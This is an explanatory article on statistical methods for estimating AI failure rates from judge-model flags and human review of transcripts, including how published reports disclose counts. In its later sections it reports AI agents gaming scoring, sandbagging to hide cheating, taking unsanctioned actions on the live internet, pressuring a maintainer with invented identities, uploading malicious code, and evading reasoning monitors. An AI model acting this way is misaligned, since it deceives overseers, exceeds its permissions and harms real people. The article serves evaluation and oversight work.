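Labeling transcripts from every new model is expensive, so testers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that these rates can differ between models, and in May 2026 Fiedler tested how such differences affect corrected comparisons.

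He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Judge models graded each response as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
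| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. The judge could barely tell right from wrong answers by Gemma 3, with a J of 0.09, but did better on Qwen 2.5, with a J of 0.38. A shared correction turns any such difference into bias, and dividing by J makes that bias larger when the judge is weak. Using Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference between the models right because it relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, but it still overstated the lead.

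Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing labels between models. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

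This check also requires the tester to label responses from each model, which is much of the work that sharing is meant to avoid. Sharing makes most sense for a series of tests on models where the tester has already found that the judge makes similar errors.

### When the human verdicts are wrong

Every method so far treats human verdicts as the truth. Suppose 1% of transcripts are failures, and the reviewers of a random sample recognize 95% of them but also call 1% of harmless transcripts failures. On average they will report a failure rate of 0.95% + 0.99%, or 1.94%. PPI and EIF estimates will then center on 1.94% instead of 1%, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting this error.

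Latent-class models try to avoid this by treating the true verdict as unknown and inferring it from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect verdicts. Hui and Walter's classic 1980 version uses two tests in two populations with different base rates. A red team might use a judge model and a human reviewer as the tests, and mild and severe attacks as the populations.

The two verdicts on a transcript can combine in four ways. In each population, the shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six, enough to solve for six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate in each population. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the same idea to predictive models and forms the two populations by grouping cases according to the model's score.

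The solution requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, which the spectrum effect makes doubtful. It also requires the two tests' errors to be independent given the true verdict. If both tests wrongly flag the same harmless transcripts, their agreement counts as evidence of real failures in the model. Two tests that always gave the same verdict would appear perfect, and the estimated base rate in the worked example would equal the apparent rate, 3.77%.

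Repeated verdicts from one judge model on the same question are not independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference answer, which produced 52,500 judgments. On the subset with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeated judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

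Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard latent-class model, which assumes independence, to these judgments in 42 settings and compared the results with human labels. In all 42, the model's 95% interval for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers excluded the human-based value, and the model underestimated the judge's total error.

Adding a single parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments raised the share of intervals containing the human-based value to 90% on the balanced part of the data, for both that error rate and the share of correct answers. The extended model needs at least five judgments per item, and it cannot work if the judge gives the same answer every time.

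*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) describes two kinds of model that allow for dependence between tests when three or more are used. The multivariate probit model is more flexible, but researchers use the latent trait model more often.

Fitting a latent-class model doesn't guarantee that its hidden category is the failure defined in the rubric. If the judge and the reviewers all tend to flag offensive language, the model may estimate how often responses are offensive rather than how often they fail. Checking this still requires a set of transcripts with carefully settled verdicts.

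### Working with limits on the judge's errors

When testers know only a range for a flagger's error rates, they can calculate the corrected rate at both ends of that range. If the sensitivity in the worked example is between 0.70 and 0.90 and the specificity is between 0.965 and 0.975, the base rate is between 0.3% and 1.9%, before allowing for chance.

If the flagger marks failures at least as often as harmless transcripts, its specificity here must be at least about 0.962, because with a lower specificity it would have flagged more than the observed 3.77% of transcripts.

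Choi and colleagues give a formula for the range of failure rates that the human labels alone support, but without assumptions about the unread transcripts, this range is too wide to use. If reviewers have read only the 377 flagged transcripts and confirmed 80 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.80% to 97%, because none or all of the unread transcripts could be failures. Drawing the sample of unflagged transcripts at random justifies a narrower range.

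In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) first use the labeled sample to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. They then search within those ranges for the sensitivity and false positive rate that, together with a failure rate, best explain both the human labels and the much larger set of judge verdicts.

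The limits prevent a small labeled sample from producing implausible error rates. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, they reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and EIF. Splitting the data by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group increased the reduction to as much as 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

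If the limits exclude the true error rates, however, the estimate is biased, and more judge verdicts do not remove the bias. For rare failures, the limit on false positives matters most. Suppose the tester in the worked example accepts a developer's claim that the flagger wrongly marks at most 2% of harmless transcripts, when the real figure is 3%. If the tester has few human labels to check that claim against, the estimated failure rate would be close to 2.3%, more than double the true rate.

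## How many transcripts people need to read

Every correction for a flagger's errors relies on human verdicts, and people read transcripts slowly. The number they need to read depends mainly on the question they are trying to answer. Thirteen transcripts may be enough to confirm that a model can fail in a certain way, while measuring a small difference between two models can take thousands.

The formulas below use 95% confidence and assume at first that transcripts are independent of each other and that reviewers make no mistakes.

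### Confirming that a failure exists

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one real failure, people need to read this many randomly chosen transcripts:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the share of those transcripts that contain a failure. In the worked example, p is 21% among the flagged transcripts, so people need to read 13 of them. Among all 10,000 transcripts, p is 1%, so they would need to read 299. If reviewers recognize only 80% of failures, p falls by a fifth and they need to read 17 flagged transcripts instead of 13. A tester who only wants one confirmed case can also start with the highest-scoring flags, because the selection doesn't need to be representative for that purpose.

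### Estimating precision

To estimate a share p to within a margin h on either side, people need to read

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

For a precision of 21% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives n = 257 flags. The run produced only N = 377 flags, and reading a large share of them leaves less uncertainty about the rest, so the required number falls to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), or about 153. That is enough to estimate precision for these 377 flags, but a tester who wants to estimate the flagger's precision on future runs of the same kind still needs to read 257.

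### Estimating a failure rate

By the same formula, estimating a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 random transcripts. Reviews of patient records need similarly large samples. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, quotes a Swedish study in which researchers planned to read the records of 2,000 hospital admissions to estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point.

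Smaller samples work only for common problems. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested flaggers that look for faulty test tasks, such as those where the agent can find the answer in a file. The researchers recommend a sample of about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less if the true rate is below 10%. That margin is too wide to distinguish a 1% rate from a 4% rate.

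Running a judge model on every transcript reduces the human reading needed, but not by much when failures are rare. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a relationship that works out to

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

Here n* is the number of human readings needed without a judge, N is the number of transcripts the judge scored, and R² measures how well its scores predict the human verdicts. In Kim's example, a judge with an R² of 0.70 scores 2,000 items, which reduces the number of human reviews needed from 200 to 65. The flagger in the worked example has an R² of only about 0.16, so it would reduce the number of readings from 1,520 to about 1,310.

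Testers save more reading by using the flags to choose transcripts. If they read all 377 flagged transcripts, the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones. The margin formula suggests that reading about 300 of those would be enough for a half-point margin, for a total of fewer than 700 transcripts.

The margin formula is unreliable when the sample contains so few failures, however. The chance that 300 random unflagged transcripts include none of the 20 missed failures is about

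(1 − 20/9,623)^300 = 0.54

So more than half the time, the tester would find nothing and might conclude that the flagger had missed nothing. The rule of three gives a more cautious estimate. If people read n transcripts and find no failures, the failure rate among such transcripts could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate a sample of n would contain no failures about 5% of the time. If they read 300 and find none, the miss rate could be as high as 1%. With the 0.80% from confirmed flags added, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.8%.

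To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to the true rate of 0.2%, a tester would have to read about 1,440 transcripts and find no missed failures. A sample of that size contains three missed failures on average, and only about one such sample in twenty would contain none, so the tester should plan to find some. The next table gives the highest plausible failure rate, at the one-sided 95% level, for each number of missed failures found.

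| Missed failures found | 300 unflagged transcripts read | 1,440 unflagged transcripts read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1.3% |

### Comparing two models

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, people need to read this many random transcripts from each model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

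Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per model, and distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700.

People have much less to read if they review only flagged transcripts. If the flagger catches 80% of failures from both models, true failure rates of 1% and 2% become confirmed rates of 0.8% and 1.6%. Under the formula, each model then needs about 2,900 tests, but the two sets of tests together produce only about 240 flagged transcripts to read.

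The reduction in reading depends on the flagger being equally sensitive to both models' failures. To check that, people have to read a sample of unflagged transcripts from each model, which adds back much of the reading.

### Bounding a rare severe failure

A tester may run thousands of tests without seeing the failure that matters most. The rule of three then gives the number of tests needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below some limit:

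n = 3 / (limit × sensitivity)

If people read every transcript and miss nothing, they need to read 3,000 without finding the behavior to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Drug-safety researchers plan studies this way. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of 1,250 patients given the painkiller had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

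With a flagger that catches 80% of severe failures, the tester needs 3,750 tests, but people read only the flagged transcripts, about 110 of them. The 80% has to be the flagger's sensitivity to severe failures, not to failures overall. If it catches only 40% of severe failures, finding none in the same tests supports a limit of 1 in 500.

Mohl and colleagues use this reasoning to decide when a benchmark passes inspection. Ruling out a flaw rate above 5% requires 59 readings that find no flaws if reviewers catch every flaw, about 75 if they catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 if the reader is software that catches half. For a 2.5% limit, they give 99 readings at perfect sensitivity and 199 at 50% sensitivity, but those figures match a 3% limit. A 2.5% limit requires 119 at perfect sensitivity and 239 at 50%.

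### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the tester can read 600 transcripts. Reading 600 random transcripts would give a margin of error of about 0.77 percentage points around the 1% failure rate. Reading all 377 flagged transcripts and 223 random unflagged ones would reduce the margin to about 0.57 points.

Under a better plan, reviewers would read every flagged transcript that would show a severe failure if the flag were correct, because one such case can matter more than the overall rate. They would sample the other flagged transcripts. Among the unflagged ones, they would concentrate on those that scored just below the flagger's cut-off, where missed failures are probably more common. The numbers in the table are invented to fit the worked example.

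| Group | Transcripts | Real failures | Read | Transcripts each reading represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that would be severe | 37 | 8 | 37 | 1 |
| Other flags | 340 | 72 | 160 | 2.1 |
| Unflagged, high score | 623 | 12 | 100 | 6.2 |
| Unflagged, low score | 9,000 | 8 | 303 | 29.7 |

The last column is the weight, which is one divided by the probability that people read a given transcript in that group. A typical sample would contain 8 failures from the top row, 34 from the next, 2 from the high-scoring unflagged group and none from the low-scoring one. These 44 failures are 7.3% of the 600 transcripts read, but that percentage is a poor estimate of the model's failure rate because the tester deliberately chose suspicious transcripts. Weighting the failures gives an estimate of 8 + 34 × 2.1 + 2 × 6.2, or about 92 failures in 10,000 transcripts (0.92%).

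Weighting also makes a large difference in practice. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References? (2026)* oversampled risky translations from Pali, and a panel of models found major errors in 6.9% of the sample. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

The plan in the table reduces the margin to about 0.37 points, which would otherwise require reading about 2,200 randomly chosen transcripts. That margin is an average over many possible samples, though. About three quarters of the time, the low-scoring group yields no failures and the estimate is usually slightly low, but the rule of three still puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.8%. If the group yields one failure, that transcript adds 0.3 points to the estimated failure rate. A tester who cares more about the upper limit than the best estimate should move more of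 the budget to the low-scoring group.

Testers can also vary the probability of selection continuously instead of forming groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Applied to transcripts, and leaving out Pinterest's adjustment for how many people viewed each item, the chance of selecting one is proportional to

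score^γ + ε

A larger γ concentrates the sample on high-scoring transcripts. The small constant ε gives every transcript some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for transcripts that had no chance of being read. The estimate then weights each selected transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Over a year at Pinterest, using the scores increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at 1. A γ of 4 favors high-scoring items so strongly that the sample occasionally includes a low-scoring item whose enormous weight can dominate the estimate.

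Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 600 readings in the table count as only about 370. That figure is too low, because the formula doesn't account for the tester concentrating on groups with more failures. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

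When the scores became less accurate in the simulation, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but its interval widened by up to 63%. A poor flagger wastes reading time but does not distort a properly weighted rate. Pinterest can label tens of thousands of items a day for one policy because a language model does most of the labeling and people check samples. A red team that relies on human verdicts has much less labeling capacity to waste.

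### Validating the flagger

Testers who want to reuse a flagger's error rates in later runs have to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Measuring sensitivity requires many confirmed failures. With 100 of them, a tester can estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 points. If 1% of transcripts contain failures, finding 100 means reading about 10,000 random transcripts.

Mohl and colleagues tried to save time by selecting up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still confirmed only 10 to 62 flaws of each type. They confirmed ten cases of broken tools, and one flagger's estimated sensitivity for that type was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

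Their results also show why a validation sample needs weights. One flagger caught 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of unclear answer formats, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, because each missed case represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had read.

When failures are rare, correcting the reported rate requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 harmless transcripts, but people don't have to read them all. Nearly every unflagged transcript is harmless, so the tester can take a random sample of 4,500 or so transcripts and read only the roughly 170 that were flagged. Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of transcripts that aren't confirmed failures then estimates the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. This method fails if missed failures are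 common.

When testers can choose how many labeled failures and harmless transcripts to collect, an equal split is usually wasteful. Lee and colleagues suggest an adaptive method:

1. Label a small pilot set, for instance ten failures and ten harmless transcripts.
2. Use it to make rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity.
3. Divide the rest of the budget so that the number of harmless transcripts per failure is about (1/apparent rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

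In the worked example, with the true error rates, this shortcut gives about 10 harmless transcripts per failure. With a budget of 1,100 labels, that ratio makes the interval about a quarter narrower than an equal split would. The paper's full variance formula gives a ratio of about 42 to one, mainly because it uses the corrected rate of 1% instead of the apparent rate of 3.77%. Moving from 10 to 42 would narrow the interval by only about another 2%, so the shortcut is good enough here.

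The pilot can mislead because ten harmless transcripts will often contain no false alarms. The method also requires transcripts whose verdicts the tester already knows or can easily guess, since the tester can't select 100 failures from transcripts nobody has read.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., April 2026) gives broader advice on validation. The guide, written by people from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organizations, recommends running the flagger first and then drawing a stratified sample from its results. The sample should cover every category the flagger can assign, different test outcomes, and cases near the cut-off. If the flagger reports only detections, people should also read transcripts it did not flag.

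For rare behaviors, the guide suggests first flagging a broader category of behavior. For example, a tester looking for agents that cheat by searching the web could flag all internet use and then have people label those cases. Synthetic examples can fill categories that remain empty.

The guide says that one careful person can label objective features, such as whether a command ran, but that subjective ones need several people. Ideally, reviewers should not know the flagger's verdict or what result the researcher expects. Mohl and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the guide, let reviewers see the flaggers' output in their main test, which may have made the flaggers look more accurate. Dubois and colleagues also advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model behind the flagger changes, because different models can interpret the same rubric differently.

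The guide gives no rule for sample size and lists the question as open. The researchers decided to label 25% of their data for their own example, a flagger that detects refusals. A fixed percentage is a poor rule because the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of failures in the sample. A random quarter of the worked example would require reading 2,500 transcripts but would include only about 25 failures, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 16 percentage points.

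### Transcripts from the same scenario or user

The formulas so far treat each transcript as new evidence. But if a model sabotages a project in one run of a scenario, it will probably do so in other runs of that scenario, so reading ten of them teaches the tester less than reading one run from each of ten scenarios. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

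Here m is the number of transcripts people read from each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a scenario. The tester multiplies the required number of readings by the design effect.

Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 1,000 scenarios run ten times each, and ρ is 0.3. If people read all ten runs of each scenario they select, the design effect is 3.7, and the 1,520 readings needed for a half-point margin become about 5,600. If they read two runs per scenario, the design effect is 1.3 and they need about 2,000 readings. It's better to spread readings over as many scenarios as possible.

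Clustering can also weaken the evidence from a clean result. If every scenario either always fails or never does, 300 clean transcripts from 30 scenarios count as only 30 independent readings. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 10% instead of 1%.

Even if people read all 10,000 transcripts, the margin for how the model would behave in new scenarios of the same kind would be about 0.37 points instead of 0.20. Reducing it much further would require more scenarios rather than more runs of the same ones.

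In studies of real use, transcripts from the same user are related in the same way, and the design effect is larger when a few users supply most of the data. In an extreme example, one user accounted for almost half of Transluce's severe monitor-evasion cases. Mohl and colleagues assume that transcripts are independent and expect any dependence to have a modest effect on their sample sizes. That assumption may be reasonable for benchmarks of distinct tasks, but it is risky for red-team runs that repeat each scenario many times.

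### What the reading costs

Published reading times for agent transcripts are mostly between 20 minutes and two hours. In *Counsel (2026)*, people checking errors reported by judge models took about 20 minutes per customer-service transcript and 30 minutes per data-analysis transcript. At 30 minutes each, the 600 readings in the budget above take 300 hours, and reading 1,440 unflagged transcripts takes 720 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person.

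Having several people check each label multiplies the time spent on a transcript. *MAADBench (2026)* describes a project in which one person spent 35 minutes labeling each transcript and four others spent 20 minutes each verifying the labels, for a total of 115 minutes per transcript. In another project, three experts needed 84.3 hours for 184 transcripts. *MAADBench* reports this as about 27.5 minutes per person for each transcript, but dividing 84.3 hours by 184 gives 27.5 minutes for all three experts combined.

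Some transcripts are too long to read properly in half an hour. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor (2026)*, a study of agents that search for information, averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. That is roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read. A language model therefore suggested where each run had gone wrong, and one person checked the suggestions against the transcript. These suggestions save time, but they can influence the reader's verdict.

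Testers can save work by double-reviewing only part of the sample. *Failure as a Process (2026)* had two people review each of 1,184 failed coding runs, while *LongRCA Bench (2026)* collected more than one set of labels for only 294 of 1,041 transcripts. A random subset like this is enough to estimate how often reviewers disagree, but it corrects mistakes only in the transcripts it covers.

A second reading is most valuable for apparent failures in the unflagged sample, because each one carries a large weight. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless transcripts failures. They would report about three false failures among the 303 low-scoring transcripts in the budget, which would count as about 90 after weighting. The estimated failure rate would nearly double. A second reviewer can read those three transcripts in an hour or two.

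Finding failures that reviewers overlook takes more work, because a second person has to read the transcripts that looked clean. A tester without a second reader can adjust the calculation for overlooked failures instead. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, reading 300 transcripts and finding none supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the miss rate, instead of 1%.

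## Reading and writing the published report

In the worked example, a report could truthfully state that reviewers examined all 377 flagged transcripts and confirmed 80 failures, but omit that nobody read the other 9,623. Most readers would then take 0.80% (80 of 10,000) for the model's failure rate. To judge that figure, they would need to know how many transcripts the software flagged, how many of them reviewers read, how many they confirmed as failures, who the reviewers were, and whether anyone read the unflagged transcripts.

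Five recent documents show how much of this testers disclose. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's tests of that model, including a search for sandbagging. In late 2025, CAISI reported cheating it had found in its own test logs. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* covers agents that acted against real people during a hacking exercise. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks models by how often they cheat. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes judge models that search ChatGPT conversations for misbehavior.

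| Document | Flagged | Checked by people | Upheld | Unflagged transcripts | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sandbagging | 20 of 1,000 | 20, by one researcher | 1 | No sample mentioned | Tests do not badly understate dangerous abilities |
| CAISI, cheating | No total | Every reported success | 4 on Cybench, 7 on SWE-bench Verified, others on CVE-Bench | Misses "still a possibility" | Successful cheating is fairly rare on most of its tests |
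| AISI, incident | No total | Experts, alongside automated scanning | 10 runs, 19 actions | The review covered all 122 runs | Such conduct is possible |
| Gray Swan, cheating | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Not on the main page | Not on the main page | Not on the main page | Some models cheat far more than others |
| OpenAI, judge models | No total | Experts labeled a test set | Combined accuracy score only | Test set includes harmless cases | Judges can find unexpected failures |

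### Twenty flags and one confirmed case

Anthropic gives the fullest counts of the five. It checked for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities because artificially low scores could lead it to apply too few safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of underperformance and, separately, for anything concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses for the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above 1 for underperformance or above 3 for concern, and upheld one of the 20.

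In the upheld case, the model had to train a predictor and submit its predictions. It used administrator access to find the correct answers, built several unfairly accurate solutions, and submitted one of the less accurate ones because a perfect score might look suspicious. Anthropic says this is "not a central example of deliberate sandbagging", since the model was apparently trying to hide its cheating rather than its ability. Anthropic still found the behavior concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier models.

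One of the 20 flags was correct, a precision of 5%, but four of the rejected flags involved cheating. In two of them the model knowingly submitted a cheating solution, and in the other two it altered the scoring system to return perfect scores. If any kind of cheating had counted as failure, five flags would have been correct and precision would have been 25%. Other flags were ordinary false alarms. In four, the model found a way to cheat, declined to use it, and submitted an honest answer with a worse score, which looks like underperformance to a grader. In five, it completed a task about jailbreaking another model, submitted a good answer, and only then said it refused to take part.

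The total of 1,000 also makes the failure look rarer than it was in the final model, because it combines 403 transcripts from that model with 597 biology transcripts from a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. All 20 flags came from the final model, so its confirmed rate is 1 in 403, or 0.25%, instead of 0.1%. If the grader caught 80% of sandbagging, as the best judges did on METR's collection, one confirmed case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

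The 80% sensitivity figure comes from another source, because the system card gives no sensitivity for this grader and doesn't mention anyone reading the 980 or so transcripts that scored below the cut-offs. The cut-offs were very low, which makes obvious misses less likely. But the grader received very long transcripts in separate pieces. This splitting produced two of the flags, and it could also hide a case whose evidence is spread across several pieces. If the researcher had read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no cases, Anthropic could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about eight remained.

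### Counts, rates and rankings

People at CAISI validated each successful cheat it reported, so its counts of successes should contain few false alarms. CAISI does not say how many of its tool's flags they rejected, so the tool's precision is unknown. CAISI also charts unsuccessful attempts, such as guessing the answer to a hacking challenge, and reports that these were much more common than successes. It mentions human validation only for the successes, so readers should trust the charts of unsuccessful attempts less.

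*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares its cheating rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with NIST's. The two rates have different denominators, since NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. He ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and reports auditing all 1,518 transcripts individually. Without any instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of runs but solved only 26.1% honestly, so they passed by cheating in 15.4% of those runs, which is 37.1% of the passes.

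So the fair comparison is between 0.3% and roughly 15%, a gap of about fiftyfold rather than more than a hundredfold. Newer models probably account for some of the gap. A different selection of tasks may also contribute, as may a definition that includes reading answer files from the test's own infrastructure. CAISI's search may also have missed cases. Auditing the same transcripts with both methods would separate these explanations.

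AISI's incident shows how one set of events can produce several rates. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts only the runs of Anthropic's own model, which gives 9 in 43, or 21%. The tenth run was one of 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, but that figure counts actions rather than failed runs.

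The interval around the 21% would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The other five models had no incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model with nine clean runs could still misbehave in up to 28% of runs.

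AISI reasonably concludes from this evidence that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new" and that it cannot say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

Gray Swan's rates, by contrast, are easy to compare between models. Each is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would mean it cheated in one of them. Some published rates, such as the 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, are impossible with 125 runs, so the number of runs must be larger for at least some models.

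False positives matter much more at the bottom of this ranking than at the top. A false positive rate of 1% could produce all of Astra's 0.8%, and a slightly different rate on Sol's transcripts could reverse the order of Astra and Sol. No plausible number of false positives explains the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the worked example's flagger, that apparent rate would correspond to a true rate of about 78%. Readers who don't know how Gray Swan checks its verdicts can therefore rely on the large gap between Gemini and the other two models, but not on the small gap between Astra and Sol.

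### Accuracy figures for the search itself

Few reports describe how well the search for failures worked. The Mythos Preview system card does so for one monitor, which wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless runs in a test of covert sabotage. Sheahan compares judge models with human experts and reports an F1 score for each model. More capable judges scored higher, with GPT-5 ahead of o3, which was ahead of o1. She attributes the improvement to better recall (sensitivity).

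An F1 score from a test set is hard to apply to real use because it depends on the base rate. The flagger in the worked example has an F1 of 0.87 when half the transcripts contain a failure and 0.34 when 1% do. Sheahan's test set deliberately contains more problem cases than ordinary ChatGPT traffic, where the same judges would score lower. With separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, a reader could calculate the F1 score at other base rates.

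Her method also starts by looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. These were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Starting with them helps find new kinds of failure but misses most failures. If a tenth of conversations showed a worsening mood, those conversations would contain only about 18% of the violations.

A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had left out.

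Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The known incidents served as planted cases for testing the search, but finding all four is weak evidence of its sensitivity. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and the engineers already knew what these four looked like.

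Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's visible reasoning. These monitors would have missed the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the upload as having no real consequences. A failure rate based on such monitors would be lowest for the models best at rationalizing their actions.

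### From a test rate to deployment

A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can mean many failures in use. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of similar uses. The next table assumes a million similar uses a day and a test of 3,000 runs in which reviewers miss no failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that the test finds no failure | Expected failures per day in use |
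|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

A clean result in 3,000 tests cannot rule out hundreds of failures a day. A claim of fewer than one a day would need about three million clean tests.

Published rates scale the same way. Anthropic reports that one kind of incident in its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or fewer than 100 per million. *Section 4a* (2026), a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that during training the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or about 500 attempts and 100 successes per million episodes. Both sets of figures count only what the monitoring detected.

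Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, but not how many people they affect. In Gray Swan's November 2026 red-teaming competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model's safeguards. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 of 4,508 (26%) did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A few skilled people, or people who found a method that kept working, produced most of the failures.

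The larger problem is that red teams do not test a random sample of uses. A model's failure rate in deployment is an average over the situations it meets:

deployment rate = sum over situations of (share of uses in that situation × failure rate in that situation)

A red-team test mostly measures how often a model fails in situations the tester has chosen. Anthropic built a simulated version of a hacking exercise that can't be solved within its rules, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. That figure doesn't show how often such a situation arises in actual use. If one use in ten million were like the exercise, there would be about eight severe failures per 100 million uses.

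Failure rates in tests often overestimate failure rates in real use because testers look for situations that provoke failure. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that other models' low rates may only mean that nobody had found the version of the scenario that would provoke them. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made a difference.

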